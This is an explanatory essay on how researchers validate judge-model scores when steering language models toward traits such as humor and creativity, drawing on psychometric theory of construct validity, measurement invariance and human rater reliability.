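# Validating outcome measures when steering language models for hard-to-define traits

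## Steering, traits and outcome measures

A language model is a program that writes text. By the end of its training it has a default manner, usually helpful and rather earnest. Steering means changing the model's behavior toward a chosen trait, such as humor, creativity or agreeableness. No instrument measures humor directly, so researchers need an outcome measure, a score that they use to decide whether the steering worked. In many current studies, a second language model supplies that score. A higher score may mean that the first model became funnier, or that its text gained features that raise the score without making it funnier. Psychologists worked on the general form of this problem for decades before language models existed, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly.

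### How steering works

Each layer of a language model turns the tokens it processes into lists of numbers called activations. The next token depends on these activations, so editing them changes what the model writes. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) took the activations for the word "Love", subtracted those for "Hate", and added the difference while a model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The model, which produced an insult without steering, now wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

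Later work mostly replaces the single pair of words with averages over many examples. In the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, the steering vector is

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

where $\mu_+$ is the average activation, at one chosen layer, over examples that have the trait, and $\mu_-$ is the average over examples that lack it. During generation the researcher replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with

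$$h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative value pushes the model away from the trait.

To build a humor vector, Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, gave a model 20 questions with instructions to be humorous, with "jokes, puns, and playful language", and the same questions with instructions to be serious. They kept only the replies that another model scored at 50 or more out of 100 for both the trait and coherence, then subtracted the average for one set from the average for the other.

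Nothing in the subtraction singles out humor. The vector contains whatever differs on average between the two sets of replies, including markers: surface features that often accompany a trait but can appear without it, such as exclamation marks in jokes or dense metaphor in fiction. A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a model represents each feature of a text as its own direction, and that the activation for a reply is roughly the sum of the directions for the features it has. (The first half of this is a common working hypothesis in the field; the second is a simplification.) Let $u_T$ be the direction for being funny and $u_M$ the direction for exclamation marks. If 3 in 10 of the "humorous" replies are funny and none of the serious ones are, while exclamation marks appear in 9 in 10 of the humorous replies and 1 in 10 of the serious ones, then

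$$v = 0.3\,u_T + 0.8\,u_M + \text{other differences}$$

Adding this vector pushes the model toward both jokes and exclamation marks, and the coefficient on exclamation marks is larger. Filtering the examples helps only if the filter can distinguish jokes from exclamation marks.

The effect of steering also depends on its strength, $\alpha$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed a simplified model mathematically and found that, as $\alpha$ grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at a lower $\alpha$ than tokens that belong to it. In a middle range, the text therefore expresses the concept and is still varied. Above that range, probability concentrates on a few tokens and the text becomes incoherent.

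Researchers can also steer a model by prompting, which puts an instruction in its input, or by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They can change the weights through further training or by scaling some of them up or down. These methods have different side effects. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering vectors matched or beat prompting on personality traits, but average coherence was 49.3 with the vectors and about 88 with prompts. Whichever method researchers use, they still have to find out whether the trait changed.

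### How researchers score the result

A rater is a person who scores or compares texts, and a judge is a language model that does the same work. The judge usually receives a question, the evaluated model's reply and a description of the trait, and returns a number, often from 0 to 100. Some studies also describe ranges of the scale in words. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), for example, labels compassion scores from 0 to 20 "dismissive/cold" and scores from 81 to 100 "exceptional empathy".

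The judge normally scores coherence separately, because strong steering can produce text that shows the trait but is useless. The scoring instructions in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) give the example of a model steered to use emojis that replies only in emojis and ignores the question. Researchers then have to balance the two scores. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, searched for the layer and strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares methods at a fixed coherence of 80, so that no method gains an advantage by producing less coherent text.

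A coherence score catches broken text, but steering can make answers worse while leaving them fluent. Wu and Henriksson had steered models answer school exam questions, and a separate judge graded the answers from 0 to 1. In the smallest of their three models, the humor vector lowered the average grade by 0.42. Failures across traits and models included invented evidence and contradictions. A coherence score also doesn't show whether the trait score measures the trait, since a dull reply with twelve exclamation marks can be coherent.

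### One funny reply and a funny model

Calling a model funny, unlike calling a joke funny, describes a tendency that should show up across tasks, whether the model is explaining a recipe, writing a toast or consoling someone whose train is late. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) defines behavioral dispositions as underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) adds a test: a profile that comes from a real trait recurs when the items, the framing or the task change.

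People with a trait show it unevenly, so a funny model need not joke in every situation. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) recounts that psychologists treat a trait as a stable average around which behavior varies with goals, setting and company. An extravert may be sociable at a party but only assertive in a negotiation. Evidence for a disposition therefore has to come from many situations, and a claim that a model has the disposition has to include which situations were chosen.

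A judge scores texts, but researchers often use those scores to make claims about models, with little explanation of how one supports the other. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, labeled 53 traits in two models. A trait counts as "steerable" if its average judge score starts below 70 and rises by at least 10 points at full strength, with an upward trend in at least one layer. "Creative/playful" earned that label in both models. The label seems to describe the model in general, but it is based on single replies to questions that the researchers wrote to bring the trait out, framed as if a pupil in elementary school were asking. Those replies are decent evidence of how the steered models answer such questions, but little evidence of whether they would plot a more inventive short story.

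Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven ways of writing the prompts used to create a steering vector. All seven moved behavior in the intended direction on average, but individual samples often moved the opposite way. A model's mean humor score can therefore rise even if the model gets much funnier on some questions and less funny on others.

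### Four ways a humor score can rise

Suppose a team adds a humor vector to a model and asks it 100 household questions. The judge's average humor score rises from 30 to 55, and coherence stays at 90. One of the questions is how to descale a kettle. The unsteered model's answer is to fill it with vinegar and water, boil it, wait an hour and rinse it twice.

The trait, here humor, may have increased. The steered model gives the same steps and adds that one rinse is enough if you have guests you would like to leave. Readers laugh, the model's other replies contain different jokes, and it also writes a funnier wedding toast when asked.

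Perhaps only the markers increased. The reply now opens with "Buckle up, kettle fans!!!" and closes with a laughing emoji, but it contains no joke, and the plain instructions in between are the same as in the old answer.

The judge may also favor something unrelated to humor. For example, the steered replies might spend three friendly paragraphs on limescale where the unsteered ones took a sentence, and the judge might give longer replies higher marks on everything. Unlike exclamation marks, length would strike hardly any reader as a sign of a joke. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that judges often conflate separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance.

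Finally, the model may have improved only on this test, which is easy to miss because the replies are funny. The team chose the steering strength by trying several values on household questions and keeping the one that scored highest. At that setting, the model ends every answer with the line about unwanted guests, and its wedding toast is no better than before. The judge reads one reply at a time, so it gives the line full credit 100 times.

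Subbiah and colleagues observed a similar effect in an experiment. They tuned vectors for writing styles on short general questions, then used them for summaries and emails, where many of the styles were much weaker. The judge and its scale changed along with the task, so the new task may not account for the whole drop. Their setup also shows how a gain can become specific to a test. The same judge filtered the examples used to build each vector, guided the choice of strength, and scored the answers to the short questions, so any quirk in its scoring could affect the result at all three stages.

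A real gain can mix all of these. The average is 55 whether all 25 points are for better jokes or only 5 are, with 12 for exclamation marks and emoji and 8 for length.

### Reliability and construct validity

In testing theory, reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when the measurement is repeated. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that the investigator has to decide whether a repetition means new items, another occasion or different raters. The professional testing standards in the American Educational Research Association's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014) also treat disagreement between qualified raters as a source of error. For a language-model judge, a repetition could mean running the same prompt again, rewording it or switching to another model. A judge that gives consistent results when the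 same prompt is rerun may still give different ones when the prompt is reworded or the model is changed.

Construct validity is how far a score reflects the trait it is said to measure. A construct is something, like humor or mathematical reasoning, that can't be measured directly the way height can. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes construct validity as the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct.

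A measure can be reliable without being valid. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 language models a personality questionnaire of 300 items, and five of the models returned the same number for every item. Those five gave the same rating to "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", so their answers were consistent but carried no information about how anxious the models are. Similarly, a judge that awards points for exclamation marks will do so each time it scores a reply, whether or not the reply shows the trait. Lee and Harris note that systematic bias can lower validity without affecting reliability. Rescoring the kettle replies therefore won't expose the problem, because it shows only the random part of the error.

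### Why creativity and humor are harder to score than language

Steering a model to answer in French poses almost none of these difficulties. People agree on what French is, a short program can detect it, and the surface features of a reply are enough to establish that it is in French. The same is true of format. *Steer Like the LLM* uses a script to check whether replies follow formatting instructions, but uses a judge for character traits.

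The same divide appears in the theory of steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that each concept has its own set of words, which keeps the mathematics tractable, but they concede that this is rarely true of abstract concepts. The assumption is nearly true for French. It is close enough for weddings that Turner and colleagues could measure the effect of a wedding vector by counting replies that contained wedding-related words; the share rose from about 2% to over 90%. No such list exists for humor. The words in the line about the guests are all ordinary, and the joke depends on what a reader infers from them. It also depends on who the reader is and whether they have heard it before. Creativity is harder to judge for another reason: originality is a comparison with other texts, so a judge that sees only one story lacks some of the information it needs.

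People also disagree about what the names of traits mean. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. A team that steers toward creativity has to choose a definition and write it into the judge's prompt. Even then, the judge may not follow it, since Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which judges' scores often reflected a different reading of a criterion from the one in the prompt.

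## Measurement theory: when a higher score means more of the trait

A team that writes a definition of creativity into a judge's prompt still has to show that the scores reflect that definition. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of anxiety and rigidity. An employer who uses a puzzle test to hire machinists can check the scores against the machinists' later work, but nobody has a comparable standard for anxiety. A committee of the American Psychological Association tried from 1950 to 1954 to specify what evidence should support a test before it is published, and it introduced the term construct validity for cases like anxiety.

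### Validity as a network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a trait gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other traits and to things people can observe. They called this system of laws a nomological network. In their view, a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In their example, the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This is the pattern we would expect if the test measured anxiety rather than ambition.

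A rough theory of humor also predicts that readers will laugh at high-scoring replies, that a joke will lose some of its effect on a second reading, and that deleting an exclamation mark will leave most jokes about as funny. Exclamation marks count as markers here because in this theory they aren't part of what makes a joke funny. Someone whose theory includes them would have to derive a prediction from that theory and test it.

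Cronbach and Meehl thought retesting people after an experimental intervention was a more powerful check on a test than retesting them after ordinary experience. In one of their examples, pupils are coached for a mental test. If their schoolwork improves along with their scores, the rise in scores is evidence for the test, but if only their test-taking improves, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Steering is also an intervention, and choosing the steering strength that a judge scores highest is worryingly similar to coaching for the test.

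They also rejected expert opinion as the final standard. A psychiatrist might call a patient rigid because he straightened a desk blotter, but that may be no better a sample of rigidity than a test item. They wrote that rigidity does not mean "social stimulus value to psychiatrists". Human judgment can still be the starting point. People first trusted thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch, then came to rely on them instead of touch because they were more consistent. On this account, a judge could in principle become a better measure of humor than the people who rate jokes.

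### Traits, methods and irrelevant content

Two tests can correlate highly just because they use the same method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A questionnaire about cheerfulness measures cheerfulness, but also people's habits in answering questionnaires, such as agreeing with every statement. To separate the effects of trait and method, researchers have to measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare the correlations.

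Measures of the same trait should agree even when their methods differ (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity). In an invented example, scores for trait A from two methods correlated at 0.57. Scores for traits A and B correlated at 0.51 when one method measured both, but only at 0.22 when a different method measured each. Campbell and Fiske attributed the difference between 0.51 and 0.22 to the shared method.

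Real tests often did worse. One example was a test of social intelligence whose "Sense of Humor" subtest correlated 0.30 and 0.31 with two other parts of the same test, memory for names and faces and recognition of mental states. It correlated 0.48 with a comprehension subtest from a separate test of mental alertness. The "Sense of Humor" subtest therefore had more in common with understanding prose than with those two parts of social intelligence.

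Using one judge to score humor, warmth and coherence measures three traits with a single method. If all three scores rise after steering, the replies may have improved on all three traits, or a general bias in the judge toward those replies may have raised every score. A second judge helps less if it comes from a similar model, because the two methods are then less independent.

For Campbell and Fiske, whether something counts as trait or method depends on what the tester wants to measure. A tendency to agree with every statement spoils a test of cheerfulness, but it is the trait itself for someone studying acquiescence. Similarly, exclamation marks are markers for a team steering toward humor but may be part of the trait for a team steering toward enthusiasm.

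*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) divides the threats to validity into construct-irrelevant variance and construct underrepresentation. Construct-irrelevant variance is reliable variation in scores that comes from something other than the trait. It includes irrelevant easiness, where a stray clue in a question lets some people answer correctly without the skill. Similarly, a model can earn humor points by using exclamation marks. Construct underrepresentation means that the assessment leaves out an important part of the trait. For example, a judge who reads one reply at a time can't assess variety across replies.

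Leaving relevant content out of a measure can change the result of an experiment. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) examined how a common class of antidepressants affected each item on a 17-item depression scale. The effects differed widely between items. For other symptoms that could reasonably belong on such a scale, the plausible effects ranged from a large improvement to a moderate worsening. The size of the drugs' measured effect on depression therefore depends partly on which symptoms the scale's designers included.

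Messick called the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs to the broader construct that the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics calls mathematical power. Similarly, dense metaphor in fiction is irrelevant to creativity if creativity means having original ideas. But if creativity includes original expression, fresh metaphors are part of the trait and only stale ones are markers.

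### Validity as causation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, objected that validity theory had come to focus on knowledge, meaning and correlation at the expense of causes. They proposed a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

The source of a correlation therefore matters. Suppose the number of exclamation marks correlates with humor across a large collection of comic writing. If writers habitually add the marks after making a joke, jokes cause higher counts. If informal occasions encourage both jokes and exclamation marks, the two can correlate although neither causes the other. In both cases, a steering vector can add the marks without adding any jokes.

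A steering study needs more than a measure that meets the definition. Suppose a judge scoring humor responds to both jokes and exclamation marks. It meets the definition because better jokes raise its scores, but a particular rise could come entirely from exclamation marks. The researcher also needs to know what other factors affect the score and whether steering changed them.

### When the audience decides

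A person can be anxious without any observer noticing, so it seems right to treat anxiety as separate from anyone's judgment of it. This is less obviously right for the humor of a joke or the creativity of a story. In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed that a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers, judging independently, agree that it is, and researchers have built a widely used rating procedure on this definition. Similarly, one view of humor is that a joke is funny if it tends to amuse a suitable audience.

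These definitions change what counts as a marker. If dense metaphor leads suitable observers to agree that a story is creative, it is part of what makes the story creative. A critic can dislike the metaphors, but can't dismiss them as mere markers without disputing who the suitable observers are. Cronbach and Meehl's remark about psychiatrists and the comparison with thermometers no longer apply, because a judge could learn to predict the observers very well but could never show that they were wrong.

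Markers can still affect scores, however. The suitable audience for a wedding toast is the guests, not a language model, so features that raise a model judge's score without amusing the guests are still markers. Even a guest's rating is only a report of amusement, and a tired or polite rater may give a high score to something that merely looks like a joke. Changing the audience also changes the definition of the trait. A reader who sees one story may find its metaphors striking, while an editor who has read forty stories by the same model that week probably won't.

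### Why agreement with people doesn't show what steering changed

On any of these definitions, a judge's score can respond to things other than the trait. Let $T$ be the amount of the trait in a text, $M$ the amount of one marker and $e$ random error. In the simplest case, the judge's score is

$$J = aT + bM + e$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the weights of the trait and the marker. If steering changes the trait by $\Delta T$ and the marker by $\Delta M$, the average score changes by

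$$\Delta J = a\,\Delta T + b\,\Delta M$$

The researcher sees only $\Delta J$ and wants to know $\Delta T$. One equation can't determine two unknowns.

Researchers often defend a judge by showing that its scores agree with people's. Suppose that they have a perfect measure of the trait to compare it with. Across ordinary texts, $T$ and $M$ each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at $\rho$. With no random error, the correlation between the judge and the trait is

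$$\mathrm{corr}(J,T) = \frac{a + b\rho}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\rho}}$$

For $\rho = 0.8$, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, this is $0.92/\sqrt{0.904}$, or about 0.97. Few researchers would doubt such a judge.

Now let steering raise the marker by two standard deviations and leave the trait alone. The score rises by $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$, which is 0.84 of its standard deviation. Among ordinary texts, a difference of 0.8 in the score goes with an average difference of 0.81 standard deviations in the trait. A researcher who relied on that relationship would report a large gain in humor when there was none. Several other combinations give exactly the same rise:

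| Change in trait | Change in marker | Change in score | What happened |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| +1.33 | 0 | +0.8 | Better jokes, same punctuation |
| +0.80 | +0.80 | +0.8 | Better jokes and more exclamation marks |
| 0 | +2.00 | +0.8 | Only more exclamation marks |
| −0.67 | +3.00 | +0.8 | Worse jokes, many more exclamation marks |

Much of the agreement arises because humor and exclamation marks tend to occur together in ordinary texts. With $a = 0$, the judge's score would depend only on exclamation marks, and it would still correlate 0.8 with humor. Steering can break the link between humor and exclamation marks, so a high correlation on ordinary texts doesn't show that the judge measures humor in steered ones.

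Checking the correlation again on steered texts may not expose the problem. If steering adds the same amount of the marker to every text, all the scores rise by 0.8 and the correlation among steered texts is still 0.97. Even in a pool with equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts, the correlation falls only to 0.89. Comparing averages is much more informative, because the judge's average rises by 0.8 while the average of the trait doesn't change.

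The equation is simpler than any real judge, whose score may depend on dozens of features and may stop rising with added exclamation marks after the fifth. These complications add unknowns, which makes a single score harder to interpret.

### Measuring the same thing before and after

Psychologists have a name for what goes wrong in the example. Measurement invariance means that a measure relates to the trait in the same way in every group or at every time. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues, in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, describe it as essential for meaningful comparisons, including comparisons between experimental conditions. Unsteered texts with trait level $T$ score $0.92T$ on average, because the usual number of exclamation marks comes with the jokes. After steering they score $0.92T + 0.8$. A text of average humor goes from 0 to 0.8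 without becoming any funnier. (A narrower question about judges, whether an edit that leaves the trait alone also leaves the verdict alone, calls for experiments on individual texts.)

Interventions can break measurement invariance in people too. In two of the experiments in *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024), some participants watched a video explaining the rules behind figural matrices, which are puzzles about completing a pattern of shapes, while others watched an irrelevant video. The trained group then did better on the puzzles than their intelligence would predict, because their scores also reflected knowledge of the rules, and statistical tests found a severe violation of invariance. In two further experiments, on interventions meant to encourage a "growth mindset", a questionnaire worked equally well for the treated and control groups until the intervention made their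 scores no longer comparable. For steering, it is therefore not enough to validate a judge on unsteered texts.

Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, state the corresponding assumption for experiments on things researchers can't observe directly. The treatment must not affect the measurement errors. Here, steering adds extra exclamation marks, which are part of the error, so the assumption fails.

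Fu and Green also show how researchers can use several measures to detect such a failure. They can estimate the ratio between two measures' scales by comparing the treatment's effects on them, or by looking at how both vary with a third measure. If the estimates differ markedly, at least one assumption is wrong. Suppose a judge's score usually rises by 10 points for each point on an audience's rating scale. If steering adds 20 points to the judge's score but almost nothing to the audience's rating, a change in humor alone is unlikely to explain both results.

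This check can't detect a bias that all the measures share. If every measure gives exclamation marks and jokes the same relative weight, all the scores will rise in the expected ratio even when only the exclamation marks increase. Five judges with the same preference would therefore pass. The measures have to differ in what they reward, as Campbell and Fiske argued for correlations.

### How psychologists check their manipulations

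Steering resembles a common kind of psychology experiment, in which researchers try to induce a mental state and then study its effects. They might insult participants to make them angry. To interpret the results, they need evidence that the insult made participants angry and did not also make them sad.

David Chester and Emily Lasko, psychologists at Virginia Commonwealth University, looked for such evidence in a 2021 study of 348 published manipulations. About 42% had none, according to VCU News' *An untested foundation*. Only 9% had a citation to earlier validation as well as their own pilot test or check, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science*. Chester stressed that the lack of evidence does not make the manipulations invalid, since nobody knows either way. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*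 that the construct validity of many popular measures is also unknown, because few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice.

A manipulation can change the intended trait and other things as well. Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024), in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control*, studied a popular task in which people recall an incident when they were, or were not, in control. Coders found that the two groups' memories differed in how emotional the events were and in which areas of life they concerned. In a new experiment with 506 participants, the conditions differed in people's general sense of control, as intended, but also in emotionality. If such a task made people more superstitious, the cause could be lack of control or bad memories. Humor vectors have a similar problem, since an instruction to be humorous changes much more than the number of good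 jokes.

Psychologists often add a manipulation check to an experiment, such as asking insulted participants how angry they feel. *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, by Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, points out that a successful check does not rule out alternative explanations. An insult that raises anger ratings may have raised sadness as well. In many steering studies, the judge's trait score is both the manipulation check and the main result, so it does not rule out alternative explanations either. Scoring neighboring qualities, such as enthusiasm and informality, would show some of the other changes. If the judge confuses enthusiasm with humor, researchers would also need another method to tell them apart.

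### Whether a trait is anything more than its measures

All this assumes that $T$ exists apart from the ways of measuring it, which a skeptic can deny. Nobody has observed humor except through some way of detecting it. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that different sets of operations define different concepts, and that strictly each should have its own name. On that view, if the judge's score defines humor and steering raises the score, humor has increased and there is nothing left to validate.

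The position is consistent, but it lets researchers claim very little. Humor as scored by one judge would be one concept, and the amusement of wedding guests would be another. A higher score would not be evidence that the guests were more amused unless someone had separately shown that the two are correlated under steering. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about counselors, who have to predict behavior in situations for which no test has a known correlation. Counselors need a general idea of anxiety to apply evidence from one situation to another. A team that calls its model funnier is likewise making a claim about humor in general.

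Campbell and Fiske cited the psychologist Benton Underwood, who defended operational definitions but warned that one might measure something quite different from what the researcher had in mind. They noted that he gave no way to check for this, and proposed defining each trait by at least two procedures, as different as possible, and looking for what the results distinctively share. They compared relying on one procedure to seeing a distorted room with one eye. Countless room shapes could produce the same image, but a second viewpoint rules out most of them.

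The skeptic's case is stronger for loosely defined traits. Cronbach and Meehl conceded that a sparse network leaves the meaning of a trait "disturbingly loose". If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can persuade one of them that a test is valid and the other that it isn't. Creativity may be several things with one name. If steering makes plots more surprising but leaves the prose as stale as before, a single creativity score hides the most useful finding, that only the plots changed. Creativity in general would then fail Borsboom and colleagues' requirement that the attribute exist, though surprise in plots might meet it.

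Splitting or renaming a trait after seeing the results is legitimate, but the new claim needs its own test. Suppose a humor vector raises a judge's score without amusing readers, and the team concludes that it has found a vector for "playful tone". The team may well be right, but by Cronbach and Meehl's rule, it now has to collect new texts and test the claim on them.

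## How reliably people rate creativity and humor

Researchers usually check a judge against ratings from people, so the check can be no better than those ratings. Two people rating independently agree only weakly about which poem is more creative or which caption is funnier. The average over a large panel is far more consistent, but a panel drawn from a different group may produce a different average that is just as consistent.

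### The Consensual Assessment Technique

Amabile turned her definition of creativity, as agreement among suitable observers, into a procedure called the Consensual Assessment Technique. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, describe its steps:

1. Researchers give everyone the same open-ended task, such as making a paper collage or writing a haiku.
2. They recruit raters who know the domain well enough to have their own sense of what is creative in it. For collages they have typically used about ten.
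3. Each rater works alone, without training, a scoring guide or a definition of creativity, and rates the products against each other rather than against the best work in the field.
4. Each rater sees the products in a different random order. Raters who all followed one order might agree because of the order.
5. If the task is new, raters also score technical skill and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal. Researchers can then see whether raters call a product creative merely because they like it or because it is well made.
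6. Researchers compute how well the raters agree. If the reliability is 0.70 or higher, they average the ratings into one score per product.

One reason to withhold the definition from raters is that those who follow a researcher's definition may agree only because they received the same instructions. Another is that a written definition may leave something out. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million real-world preference judgments, such as upvotes, book deals and prizes, on 2.8 million texts. They compared how well models predicted these judgments from criteria stated in words and from the texts themselves. Stated criteria captured at least 85% of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review.

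When raters score texts relative to one another, steered and unsteered texts have to go into the same pool. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, told raters to spread poems roughly evenly over a scale from 1 to 6. If one panel following that instruction rated only steered poems and another rated only unsteered ones, both sets would average near 3.5, regardless of the steering's effect.

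### From one rater to the mean of many

Let $r$ be the average correlation between two raters' scores for the same texts. Researchers treat $r$ as the reliability of a single rater. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of $n$ raters:

$$R_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The formula follows from splitting each rater's scores, scaled to have a variance of 1, into two parts. One part, with variance $r$, is common to all raters, and the other, with variance $1-r$, differs from one rater to the next. Averaging $n$ raters' scores leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the rest by $n$, so the common part's share of the variance is $r/(r+(1-r)/n)$, which is the formula rearranged.

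If one rater's reliability is 0.2, the mean of 16 raters reaches

$$\frac{16 \times 0.2}{1 + 15 \times 0.2} = \frac{3.2}{4} = 0.8$$

When a single rater's reliability is 0.2, the average of four raters' scores has a reliability of only 0.5, and it takes 36 raters to reach 0.9. Most creativity studies report Cronbach's alpha, which is nearly the same number. Because alpha also describes the panel's average, it can be high even when individual raters hardly agree with one another.

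### Experts and novices

In the poem study, college students had ten minutes to write a haiku on a science-fiction theme. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated about 205 poems. In a second study, *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009), ten writers and 106 students rated 203 short stories. The last column below comes from inverting the Spearman-Brown formula.

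| Texts | Raters | Reliability of the panel's mean | Reliability with ten raters | Implied reliability of one rater |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poems | 10 poets | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.33 |
| Poems | 106 students | 0.935 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Stories | 10 writers | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.55 |
| Stories | 106 students | 0.925 | 0.533 | 0.10 |

The student panel rated poetry more consistently than the panel of poets only because it had more members. It would take about 37 students to match the consistency of ten poets.

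Adding more students would not have reproduced the poets' ratings, however. The two panels' average ratings correlated at only 0.216. A standard correction for rater noise divides this by the square root of the product of the two panels' reliabilities, so even with unlimited raters on both panels the correlation would be only about $0.216/\sqrt{0.832 \times 0.935} \approx 0.24$. The students agreed with each other, but mostly about something different from what the poets agreed about.

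For the stories, the two panels correlated at 0.71, or 0.77 after the same correction. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the panels agreed more on stories than on poems because students read more fiction than poetry. The experts' ratings were also about twice as spread out for stories as for poems, so the stories may have differed more from each other, which would make the differences easier to see.

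Expertise doesn't always make a big difference. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, review a study of fashion illustrations in which three experts agreed with one another no better than three novices did. In another study they review, novices' ratings of films correlated very highly with critics' ratings, though the critics gave lower scores.

These results are a problem for the technique's account of validity. Hennessey and colleagues hold that, by definition, agreement among appropriate raters "is equivalent to construct validity". But both poetry panels were reliable, and they can't be measuring the same thing. Researchers therefore have to decide which panel is "appropriate", and no reliability statistic helps with that. Kaufman and colleagues are more cautious, noting that experts may agree and still use inappropriate standards or misunderstand the instructions.

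### Intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

Two other statistics appear often in studies of raters. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the texts:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance between texts, $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance in rater severity, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. This version measures absolute agreement. The consistency version leaves out $\sigma_r^2$, and the versions for the mean of $n$ raters divide the error terms by $n$.

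Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha_K = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference. The statistic is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. It also works with categories or rankings, and when raters skip some texts.

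Cseh and Jeffries repeat an example in which one rater always scores two points higher than another. If the lower rater gives four jokes 1, 2, 3 and 4, the higher one gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6. The intraclass correlation is then 1.00 for consistency but 0.45 for absolute agreement, and Krippendorff's alpha is 0.22.

The consistency figure doesn't show that the second rater gives higher scores, and Krippendorff's alpha doesn't show that both raters ranked the jokes identically. Because alpha describes individual ratings, a low value doesn't mean that a large panel's mean is unreliable. An intraclass correlation for a panel's mean can be high even when individual raters agree little.

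Both statistics also depend on which texts the researchers chose. If the error variance is 1 and the variance among the texts is also 1, the intraclass correlation for consistency is 0.5. If the error variance stays the same but the variance among the texts is only 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.2. Twenty toasts from one model may well resemble each other more than twenty toasts from twenty people, so low agreement about them doesn't necessarily mean the raters are careless.

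Differences in raters' severity matter most when different raters see different texts. In *Applying many-facet Rasch modeling in the assessment of creativity*, Primi, Silvia and colleagues (2019) compared three people who had rated metaphors. They estimated that the most lenient rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighboring scores were about six times those of the most severe rater. If the lenient rater scored the steered texts and the severe one scored the rest, steering would appear to work. Statistical correction helped only a little in their tests. After they deleted a third of the ratings, it raised the correlation with the full data from 0.90 to 0.93, and with more than half deleted it made no difference. It is simpler to have each rater score equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts.

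### Ratings of captions and jokes

Humor researchers also rely on ratings averaged across several people. In *Humor creation during efforts to find humorous cognitive reappraisals of threatening situations*, eight raters scored 477 humorous ideas from 0 to 3, with an intraclass correlation of 0.73. The researchers used so many raters because people differ greatly in what they find funny. An intraclass correlation can describe the reliability of either a single rater or the mean of all the raters, so researchers should say which version they computed. If 0.73 describes the mean of the eight, a single rater's reliability was about 0.25. If it describes one rater, the mean's reliability would be about 0.96.

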